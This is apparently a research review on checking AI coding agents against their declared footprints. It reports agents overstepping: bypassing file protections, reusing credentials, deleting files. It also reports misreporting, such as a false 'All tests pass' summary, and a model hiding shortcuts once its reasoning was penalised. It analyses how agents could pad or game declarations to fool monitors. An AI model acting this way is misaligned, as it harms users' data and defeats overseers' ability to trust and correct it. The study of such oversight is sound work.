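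Under this formula, a configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, so it always runs at the default threshold, however much damage the simulator predicts. If a restart is the only proposal and the simulator predicts even slight degradation, its blast radius is automatically the largest among the proposals, so the restart goes to a person. Dividing by a fixed maximum would avoid the problem with restarts, but preventing a damaging rollback would require a separate limit on the blast radius.

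Cai and colleagues tested the system on a simulated social network with five kinds of fault, in 500 trials.

| | Model acts directly | Five repair types, no simulator | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services damaged by the repair | 25.6% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Repairs sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

More than half of the reduction in damage came from limiting the model to five types of repair, which required no forecast. GuardedAct reduced the damage further, but some of that improvement may be due to the people who reviewed 35% of the repairs. The simulation added about eight seconds per repair. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to under 2%, but it sent 80% of repairs to a person and lowered the recovery rate from 94% to 65%.

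The language model in these tests was about as capable as GPT-4, so a current one might propose better repairs. But it wouldn't correct the simulator's forecasts, which assume that the dependency graph is complete. A service missing from the graph adds nothing to the predicted blast radius, even if the repair takes it offline.

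## Does a mismatch mean harm, and does a match mean safety?

Some forecasts will be wrong, so a monitor that compares declared and actual footprints will keep finding differences. Reviewing those differences is useful only if they tend to accompany harm. A large study of agents' plans found no such link, but it measured something narrower than a footprint.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. They compared what each agent said it would do with the log of its tool calls. To make sentences comparable with tool calls, they sorted both into six types of action: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising the work, and everything else. They then calculated

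Div(*P*, *L*) = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

where *P* is the sequence of planned steps, |*P*| is the number of steps in it, and *L* is the log. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The result is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order and 1 if it carried out none.

In the logging upgrade, the agent planned three edits and a download, so |*P*| is 4. It then read an access token and made five edits, but downloaded nothing. The longest shared sequence is three edits, which gives 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Reading the token and making two extra edits don't change this result, because only unmatched planned steps raise it. Applied to footprints, the formula counts unused declarations but not undeclared effects.

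In the 2,646 sessions with both a recognisable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether developers were more likely to later modify or remove an agent's code if the agent had strayed further from its plan. They found no association (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35).

Dropping a planned step therefore seems to be an ordinary part of the work, and an unused declaration is a poor warning sign, as it was with Terraform's plans. The result is little evidence about undeclared effects, because the formula leaves them out. The six types are also very broad, since running the tests and deleting a database both count as executing a command. Later edits are a weak proxy for harm, because developers rewrite sound code when their requirements change, and a leaked password may not lead to any change in the code.

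The study gives a good reason to keep an independent record of what agents do. The agents' final summaries mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of the log. One agent wrote "All tests pass" in its summary after a session in which it never ran the tests.

### How often agents exceed the task

An agent can also keep to its plan and still do more than the user asked. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when the request is harmless and nobody is attacking the agent. They wrote 1,000 scenarios that each contain a temptation, such as a credentials file near the task, and ran 500 tests on each of 20 combinations of harness and model. In 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, the agent did something the request hadn't authorised. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with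 GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5, and the choice of harness explained more of the variation than the choice of model.

The researchers call this result an elicitation rate. It measures how often a determined tester can provoke the behaviour, so it doesn't mean that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday tasks. The software used part of each test budget on scenarios that had already caused trouble, and it added text or files that nudged the agent to overreach. The researchers also counted any unrequested new or deleted file, even one the user would have accepted. On 12 combinations that an earlier benchmark had also covered with a fixed set of prompts, SNARE's average was 22.07%, compared with 9.76% for the earlier benchmark.

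*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the files before and after each run, which is close to what a footprint monitor would do. It tested four harnesses with models from 2025. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the ten combinations of harness and model.

| Task | Created unrequested files | Modified unrelated files | Deleted files without being asked |
|---|---|---|---|
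| Writing a function | 0–10% | 0–3% | 0–0.5% |
| Moving or deleting files and functions | 0–7% | 0–22% | 4–24% |
| Running or testing a function | 3–79% | 0–30% | 0–4% |

The 79% figure is for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which deleted nothing in those runs. The unrequested files were largely test and draft scripts, which clutter a project but rarely damage it. The deletions are more worrying. They were most common in tasks that already involved moving or deleting files, where a vague declaration would have covered many of them.

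Code that a task doesn't need is also common in human work. In the agents' patches that Goel and colleagues tested block by block, an average of 11% of the code blocks were unneeded. The same test found that about 14% of the blocks in human developers' patches were unneeded, although the agents did slightly worse than the humans on a stricter test. Further checks found that 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error. More than half of the agents' unneeded blocks were inside functions that the developer had also changed, so they would have matched a footprint that listed files or even functions.

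The amount of extra work also varies between agents. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, found that successful runs by Qwen models often changed more than the reference solution, while the larger Claude models more often matched its scope. They advise teams to establish what is normal for each combination of model and harness before using patch size as a warning sign. A monitor could use the same kind of baseline for undeclared effects.

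### Exceeding authority without doing much damage

How far an agent oversteps is different from how much harm it does. If the PocketOS agent had deleted only test data, it would still have overstepped, but hardly anyone would have noticed.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, score separately how far an agent's actions went past the user's mandate and how serious the consequences were. They cut a real coding session partway through and let a language model continue it, playing the user and supplying the results of tool calls, while the model under test plays the agent. A language model acting as judge then gives each score on a scale from 1 to 10. With a single score, a harmless breach and a small breach with serious consequences could be rated the same.

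The 900 audits covered three models in three situations. In one, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Depending on the model, the agent bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, yet the average overeagerness score was below 1.8 for every model. Some agents may have mistaken the error for a fault that needed fixing, and two of the three models stopped bypassing the protection once the project's instructions prohibited such edits. Agents used a colleague's credentials much less often, in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.

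A footprint check could miss even a clear breach of this kind. In one audit, GPT-5.6 Terra found that the operating system had marked a file as unchangeable and recognised this as a deliberate protection. It said it would clear the mark on that one file and then did so, so its statement matched its action. In another situation, the user only asked questions, but Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 sessions. If it had declared those edits first, its declared and actual footprints would have matched too.

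### Harm inside the declared footprint

A footprint lists what an agent will access and how, but not whether the agent will do the right thing there. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, the agent has to write a script that moves a database to a new format, reusing the existing configuration. Four combinations of harness and model all copied production credentials into the script. An agent could accurately declare that it would read the configuration and write `migration.sql`, and still put a password where anyone with the script can read it.

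*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, an account published in August 2026, describes a similar problem with an ordinary tidying job. Its author had asked an agent to clean up a folder of notes. The agent gathered the bookmarks from the notes into one table of 723 rows, then deleted 474 files. The author read the agent's detailed report, counted the deletions, opened four files the agent had kept, compared about eight rows with the original notes, and found that everything matched.

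Later that night, a separately written program found that the agent's conversion had taken only the first web address from each note, although ninety notes contained more than one. The missing addresses added 196 rows, bringing the table to 919. The author could recover them because Git still held the deleted files.

If the agent had declared that it would create one table and delete those 474 files, precision and recall would both have been 100%. Declaring the number of rows wouldn't have helped either if the agent had got the number from the same faulty conversion. The author's sample missed the error because it was drawn from the finished table, where a missing address has no row to check. A better check is to list every address in the notes and look for each one in the table.

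Totals alone can also mislead. The author built an exercise with five invented notes, in which one deliberately faulty result contains a wrong address but leaves every count unchanged. Only comparing each address with its source catches the error. In formal specification, this is a postcondition check, and somebody has to write it for the particular task.

A suspicious change can also be reasonable. Bobadilla and colleagues counted any run that altered the test file as cheating, but in four of their tasks the file was too broken to run, so the agent may just have been repairing it.

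A check can instead compare the observed effects with the user's request and ignore the agent's declaration. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, which runs each shell command in a sandbox and records its effects. A separate language model then decides whether those effects fit the request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

The Caper evaluation measures false alarms as well as missed harm. It uses 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each paired with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Damage got through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. When the reviewing model received predicted effects instead of observed ones, it prevented some harm but blocked harmless commands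 no less often. Caper's advantage comes from seeing what the command did, which a footprint monitor would also record. But a destroyed file is much easier to spot in a list of effects than a table with 196 missing addresses.

### How many alarms would be real

Since most actions are harmless, a check can catch most of the harmful ones and still raise mainly false alarms. The figures below are illustrative. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 0.5% are harmful, and the check flags 80% of the harmful ones and 9.7% of the rest. The 9.7% is the share of calls that Aegis sent to a human in its trial.

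- Harmful actions: 10,000 × 0.005 = 50, of which the check flags 40.
- Harmless actions: 9,950, of which the check flags about 965.
- Share of flags that are real: 40 / (40 + 965) = 4.0%.

A reviewer would see about 24 false alarms for each real one. Even if the check caught every harmful action, only 4.9% of alarms would be real, because the false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be real, the check could flag only about 0.4% of harmless actions. The median session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection contained 59 actions, so flagging 9.7% of harmless actions would produce nearly six false alarms in a typical session.

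Existing monitors may do better than this, but false alarms are still a problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but also flag 29.3% of harmless runs. Some of the noise is easy to remove. Before an agent starts work, Caper records which files the shell opens by itself and subtracts them from later records. It then drops other routine events, which in one example reduced a 165-kilobyte record to a 3.4-kilobyte report. Without a similar step, a footprint monitor would list every system library a program loads as an undeclared effect.

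A monitor can also interrupt people only for mismatched actions that are hard to undo or involve something sensitive, such as credentials, payments or live customer data, and log the rest for later. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, 0.3% of actions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Those patterns don't cover reading a credential or sending a message, so suppose that 200 of the 10,000 actions (2%) are irreversible or sensitive, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones.

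| | Interrupt for every flag | Interrupt only for irreversible or sensitive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | 10,000 | 200 |
| Harmful actions among them | 50 | 40 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 40 | 32 |
| False alarms | 965 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are real | 4% | 67% |

The share of flags that are real alarms rises because harm is far more common among the 200 actions, at 20% instead of 0.5%, and not because the check is more accurate. If only 20 of the harmful actions were among the 200, 48% of the flags would be real. If harm were no more common among them than elsewhere, the share would still be 4%. The check might also make more mistakes with sensitive actions. If it flagged 30% of the harmless ones in this group, the share would fall from 67% to 40%.

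The drawback of this grading is that eight of the harmful actions the check flags would go into a log with about 950 false alarms, where someone might find them late or never. That is acceptable for a file the user can restore, but less so for a small error that spreads before anyone reads the log. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) makes the related suggestion that permission prompts could show whether an action can be undone, so that users don't treat all actions of one type as equally risky.

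### Whether reviewers look closely

Better alarms help only if people act on them. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But if people approved harmful actions at the same rate, they would stop only about 3 of the 40 that the check flags in the first column.

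Some evidence suggests that scrutiny declines with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers across 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of its quality.

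*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending every action for review can be less safe than sending fewer. Experienced users may already be adjusting to limited attention in a different way. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they approve actions automatically more often than newcomers do, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

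Fewer and better-chosen requests may not be enough, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. For another group, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven oversteps, for the participants to decide. So 70% of this group's prompts concerned an overstep, about the same share as in the second column of the illustration, yet the group blocked only 53.9% of the oversteps.

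A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked about 40%. They chose "ask" for most categories, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps the system prompted them about.

Here too, overstepping wasn't the same as harm. In the group that judged every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. People seem to have judged the likely consequences more than whether anyone had asked for the action. Participants had nothing real at stake, and a session of about eleven minutes can't show how people would respond after months of prompts. The prompts also described each action neutrally, without saying that it fell outside the task. A footprint monitor could warn people that the agent hadn't declared the action, but Yan didn't test whether this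 would make them more careful.

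## Does declaring change what the agent does or says?

A declaration might also change how the agent behaves. The list is in the agent's input when it starts work, so it might help keep the agent to the task. But if a mismatch between the list and the agent's actions has consequences, the agent might write a different list and work just as before.

### When the user states the limits

The most hopeful evidence comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 76 small tasks, each of which gives the agent an opportunity to overstep. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest.

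Each task had two prompts, one with a block stating what the user had authorised and one without it. The files and the rules for judging the run were the same for both. The researchers logged shell commands and the harness's tool calls, and compared the files before and after each run. They counted a run as overstepping if, without authorisation, the agent changed anything or read somewhere sensitive, such as the SSH key folder.

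| Model, running in Claude Code | Overstepped with the statement | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

GLM-4.6 overstepped in 0 tasks when the limits were stated, compared with 13 out of 76 when they were not. All three differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Qu and colleagues present them as a problem for test designers, because an agent that has read the limits no longer has to work them out. The same result is good news for people who use agents, since a short block of text prevented most of the overstepping.

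The effect was much smaller in their main benchmark of 500 tasks, which also varied the wording, the files and the temptations. Without an explicit statement, GLM-4.6 overstepped 2.6 percentage points more often and MiniMax-M2.7 3.1 points more often, and neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had built the 76 tasks by hand to isolate the statement, and they regard the larger figures from that set as an upper limit for tasks sensitive to it. Those figures also varied between runs. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of cases in one run and 6.6% in a second.

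The harness mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of the 500 tasks in Claude Code and in 1.1% of those it finished in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed more tasks across the three models, 74.8% compared with 69.9% for Claude Code. But in the SNARE tests, OpenHands with GLM-5 had the highest rate of overstepping of all.

Agents are less likely to keep to stated limits that block their goal. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something its instructions ruled out. The agents broke their instructions in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Caldwell and colleagues call these rates an upper bound, because real tasks often have a permitted route to the goal. An agent that finds halfway through the logging upgrade that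 it must edit an undeclared `audit.py` faces a milder version of this conflict, unless it can amend its list.

### When the agent states them itself

In both experiments, the limits came from the user. An agent may treat its own declaration differently, because a declaration is partly a forecast, while a user's limit is an instruction. Comparing the same agent on the same tasks with and without declaring its footprint first would settle this, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

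Bobadilla and colleagues came closest to testing this with EPISTEME, but they required declarations in every run, so they had no runs without them for comparison. In 44 runs, the agent declared the cheat and then carried it out, so writing down a bad intention doesn't reliably stop an agent from acting on it. In 72 of its 197 runs, Qwen3-235B read the code and ran the tests, then stopped without changing any files. Having to give reasons may have encouraged that restraint, or the model may have stopped anyway.

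*Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on promises that agents can't keep, gives further reason for doubt. It cites one study in which agents agreed to instructions about how to work and then broke them, and another in which models broke public promises when they stood to gain.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) tested commitment more generally, comparing a prompt that pushed an agent to commit with filler text of the same length. Agents' behavior was more consistent under the commitment prompt than under the filler, but the difference from agents with no added text was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There was no evidence that commitment made the answers more accurate.

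A declaration may work better if the harness keeps showing it to the model. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), a program outside the model stored the commitments of an agent playing an interactive game. The agent never abandoned its plan when it had the store, but did so at essentially every step without it. That result comes from one game and only two usable runs without the store.

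*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) covers 21,120 runs of a programming agent using four models. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced departures from it and helped the agent solve more tasks. However, the plans came from the researchers, not the agent, and the agent did worse with a poor plan than with none. Reminding an agent of its declaration could therefore make it stick to its forecast even when the forecast is bad.

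Do et al. argue that agents overstep because they misuse their tools, which better prompting alone wouldn't fix. Their remedy combined written guidelines with purpose-built tools, and it reduced misbehaviour by 52% in the smolagents harness and by 32% in OpenHands. Those figures don't separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the tools.

A direct test would need at least three versions of each task: one where the agent declares nothing, one where it declares its footprint, and one where it writes an unrelated note of similar length. The unrelated note is needed because pausing to write anything might make an agent more careful. The test should count effects outside the task's scope rather than divergence from the declaration, since an agent can reduce divergence just by listing more effects.

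### Why it can pay to declare too much

Suppose each undeclared effect costs the agent μ and each unused declaration costs λ. The costs might be points lost in training, or delays and refusals during the task. If the agent will touch an item with probability *p*, declaring it costs λ(1 − *p*) on average, and leaving it out costs μ*p*. Declaring is cheaper when λ(1 − *p*) < μ*p*, which rearranges to

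*p* > λ / (λ + μ)

With λ at 1 and μ at 9, the threshold is 0.1, so an agent minimising its expected cost declares anything it has more than a 10% chance of touching. For the logging upgrade, with invented probabilities, the costs would be:

| Item | *p* | Cost of declaring | Cost of leaving out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pyproject.toml` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 8.91 | Declare |
| `audit.py` | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.70 | Declare |
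| Access token | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.35 | Declare |
| Billing team's settings | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Leave out |

This list is useful because the developer learns about the token in advance. But the same penalties can produce a useless list. If a project has 1,000 files and the agent has a 12% chance of touching each, the average penalty is 880 for declaring all of them and 1,080 for declaring none, so the agent declares them all. It then touches about 120 files, and no edit within the project can show up as undeclared.

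When λ is 0, the threshold is also 0, and the agent scores best by declaring everything it could conceivably touch. Recall alone has this flaw, as does the one-sided gap in Aegis' ActionClaim. Penalizing only unused declarations has the opposite flaw, because an agent can avoid any penalty by declaring nothing.

Raising the penalty for undeclared use of dangerous items can make the agent over-declare them. If the penalty is 99 for an undeclared credential read and still 1 for an unused declaration, the threshold falls to 0.01. The agent will then list credentials on nearly every task, and reviewers will get used to seeing them. To keep the threshold at 0.1, the penalty for an unused credential declaration would have to be 11.

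The agent can also change *p* by changing what it does. Once it has declared a file, it can avoid the charge for an unused declaration by opening the file needlessly. It can avoid the charge for an undeclared effect by leaving out a necessary edit, much as some models trained with impact penalties did. A flat charge *c* for every declared item, used or not, removes the reason to open files needlessly, and the agent then declares an item when *p* > *c*/μ. But the agent still has a reason to skip necessary edits unless it can amend its declaration. If amendments carry no extra charge, it can add each item just before touching it and avoid any charge for a bad forecast.

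Asking the agent for probabilities avoids some of this. Suppose the agent gives each item a probability *q* and receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if it touches the item and *q*² if it doesn't. Its expected penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*. For `audit.py`, the honest answer of 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while answering 1 gives 0.70 and answering 0 gives 0.30. The owner, instead of the agent, can then decide how likely the agent must be to touch an item for it to count as declared. Sato's format already asks for the agent's confidence, though only in the action as a whole. This scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but the agent could still lower its penalty by making its actions easier to forecast, including by skipping awkward parts of the job.

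### Budgets and review

A simpler remedy is to limit how much an agent may declare. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a certificate that a server issues for each user request. The certificate limits the kind of effect, the number of items and the extent of any changes. If the logging upgrade had a budget of five edits, the agent would have to pick the five files it was most likely to need.

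The budget has to count the files an entry covers, or the agent can declare the whole project folder as one item. The budget also has to suit the job, since a kernel build writes far more files than a library upgrade. It could count edits to existing source files and leave out generated files, though somebody would then have to define which files are generated.

Broad declarations could also go to a reviewer. Too many referrals would tire reviewers again, so the harness might first ask the agent for a narrower list. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization* raises the question of whether an ambiguous request should reduce the agent's authority or trigger a review. For an over-broad list, reducing authority is the safer default when no reviewer is available, because the agent can ask for more later. A harness could also track precision over many tasks. One unused declaration means little, but an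 agent that regularly uses only a tenth of what it declares is probably padding its lists.

In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts the session, not the agent, declares which resources and actions the task needs. The system checks that the declaration stays within the access already granted. This removes the agent's incentive to pad the declaration, but whoever writes it may not know that the upgrade will involve `audit.py`. If the agent attempts an action outside the declaration, the system can refuse it, allow it with extra logging, or allow it and flag the deviation, depending on a setting the agent can't change.

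### Alarm or training signal

An agent benefits from over-declaring only if divergence has negative consequences for it. In the EPISTEME experiment there were none, because the findings affected neither the agents' work nor their training. The agents had no reason to hide their cheats from the journal, which may help explain why they admitted to so many.

Using divergence only as an alarm preserves that candour but doesn't improve the agent's forecasts. Training the agent on divergence might, because a monitor could provide thousands of corrected lists, whereas human developers seldom learn why their forecasts were wrong. Su and colleagues got better forecasts by training models on recorded breakage. But a penalty for divergence rewards anything that reduces it, so a model could learn to forecast better or stay within its task, but it could also learn to write longer or vaguer lists.

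In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, its own account of its work. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

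Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, so the model wasn't cheating less. In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

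This is only an analogy for footprints, because the model wasn't declaring files or permissions. It was also one small run, separate from any production model. More importantly, leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning helped the model avoid the penalty, whereas leaving a file out of a declaration would increase the penalty if the monitor recorded the edit. Training on divergence would therefore be more likely to produce padded declarations than omissions, at least for effects the monitor can record.

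The analogy is closest for the free-text reasons that EPISTEME collects. Those reasons exposed every cheat the journal caught, and there is no independent record to check them against. If a developer penalised agents for admitting to a cheat in their reasons, the agents might learn to omit the admission, as Google's model did. Bobadilla and colleagues cite research in which a weaker model detected cheating far better from another model's reasoning than from its actions alone. They also cite evidence that such reasoning can misrepresent why a model gave an answer, so it is useful but not fully reliable even without a penalty.

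A developer could instead train a separate model to forecast footprints and leave the acting agent's rewards alone. The forecasts would improve without giving the agent a reason to change what it writes. The monitor could then compare the lists from the forecaster, the agent and the recorder. If the agent declared far more than the forecaster expected, a reviewer could ask why before the work began. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement. Even without training, there would be some pressure towards padded lists if a company chose between agents by their divergence scores, because the agents that padded would look the most accurate.

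An agent might also misstate its footprint deliberately. A mismatch between the declared and actual footprint is poor evidence of this, because honest forecasts, like those of Ericsson's developers, are often wrong. An agent's stated reasons can be just as hard to interpret. In five EPISTEME runs, the cheat could not be detected from the agent's journal. In three, the agent edited a test but gave a reason that only described the problem, for example that the test was incorrect. In the other two, it gave only a general reason. Both kinds of entry could be either concealment or imprecise writing.

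If an agent makes a false declaration about an effect the monitor records, the declaration contradicts the monitor's record and someone can investigate. The owner has only the agent's word about any other effects. A long run of accurate declarations doesn't change this, because an agent that was honest only when it expected a check could build up the same history as one that was always honest. An owner who widened an agent's access because of that history would give up restricted access, the one protection that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.
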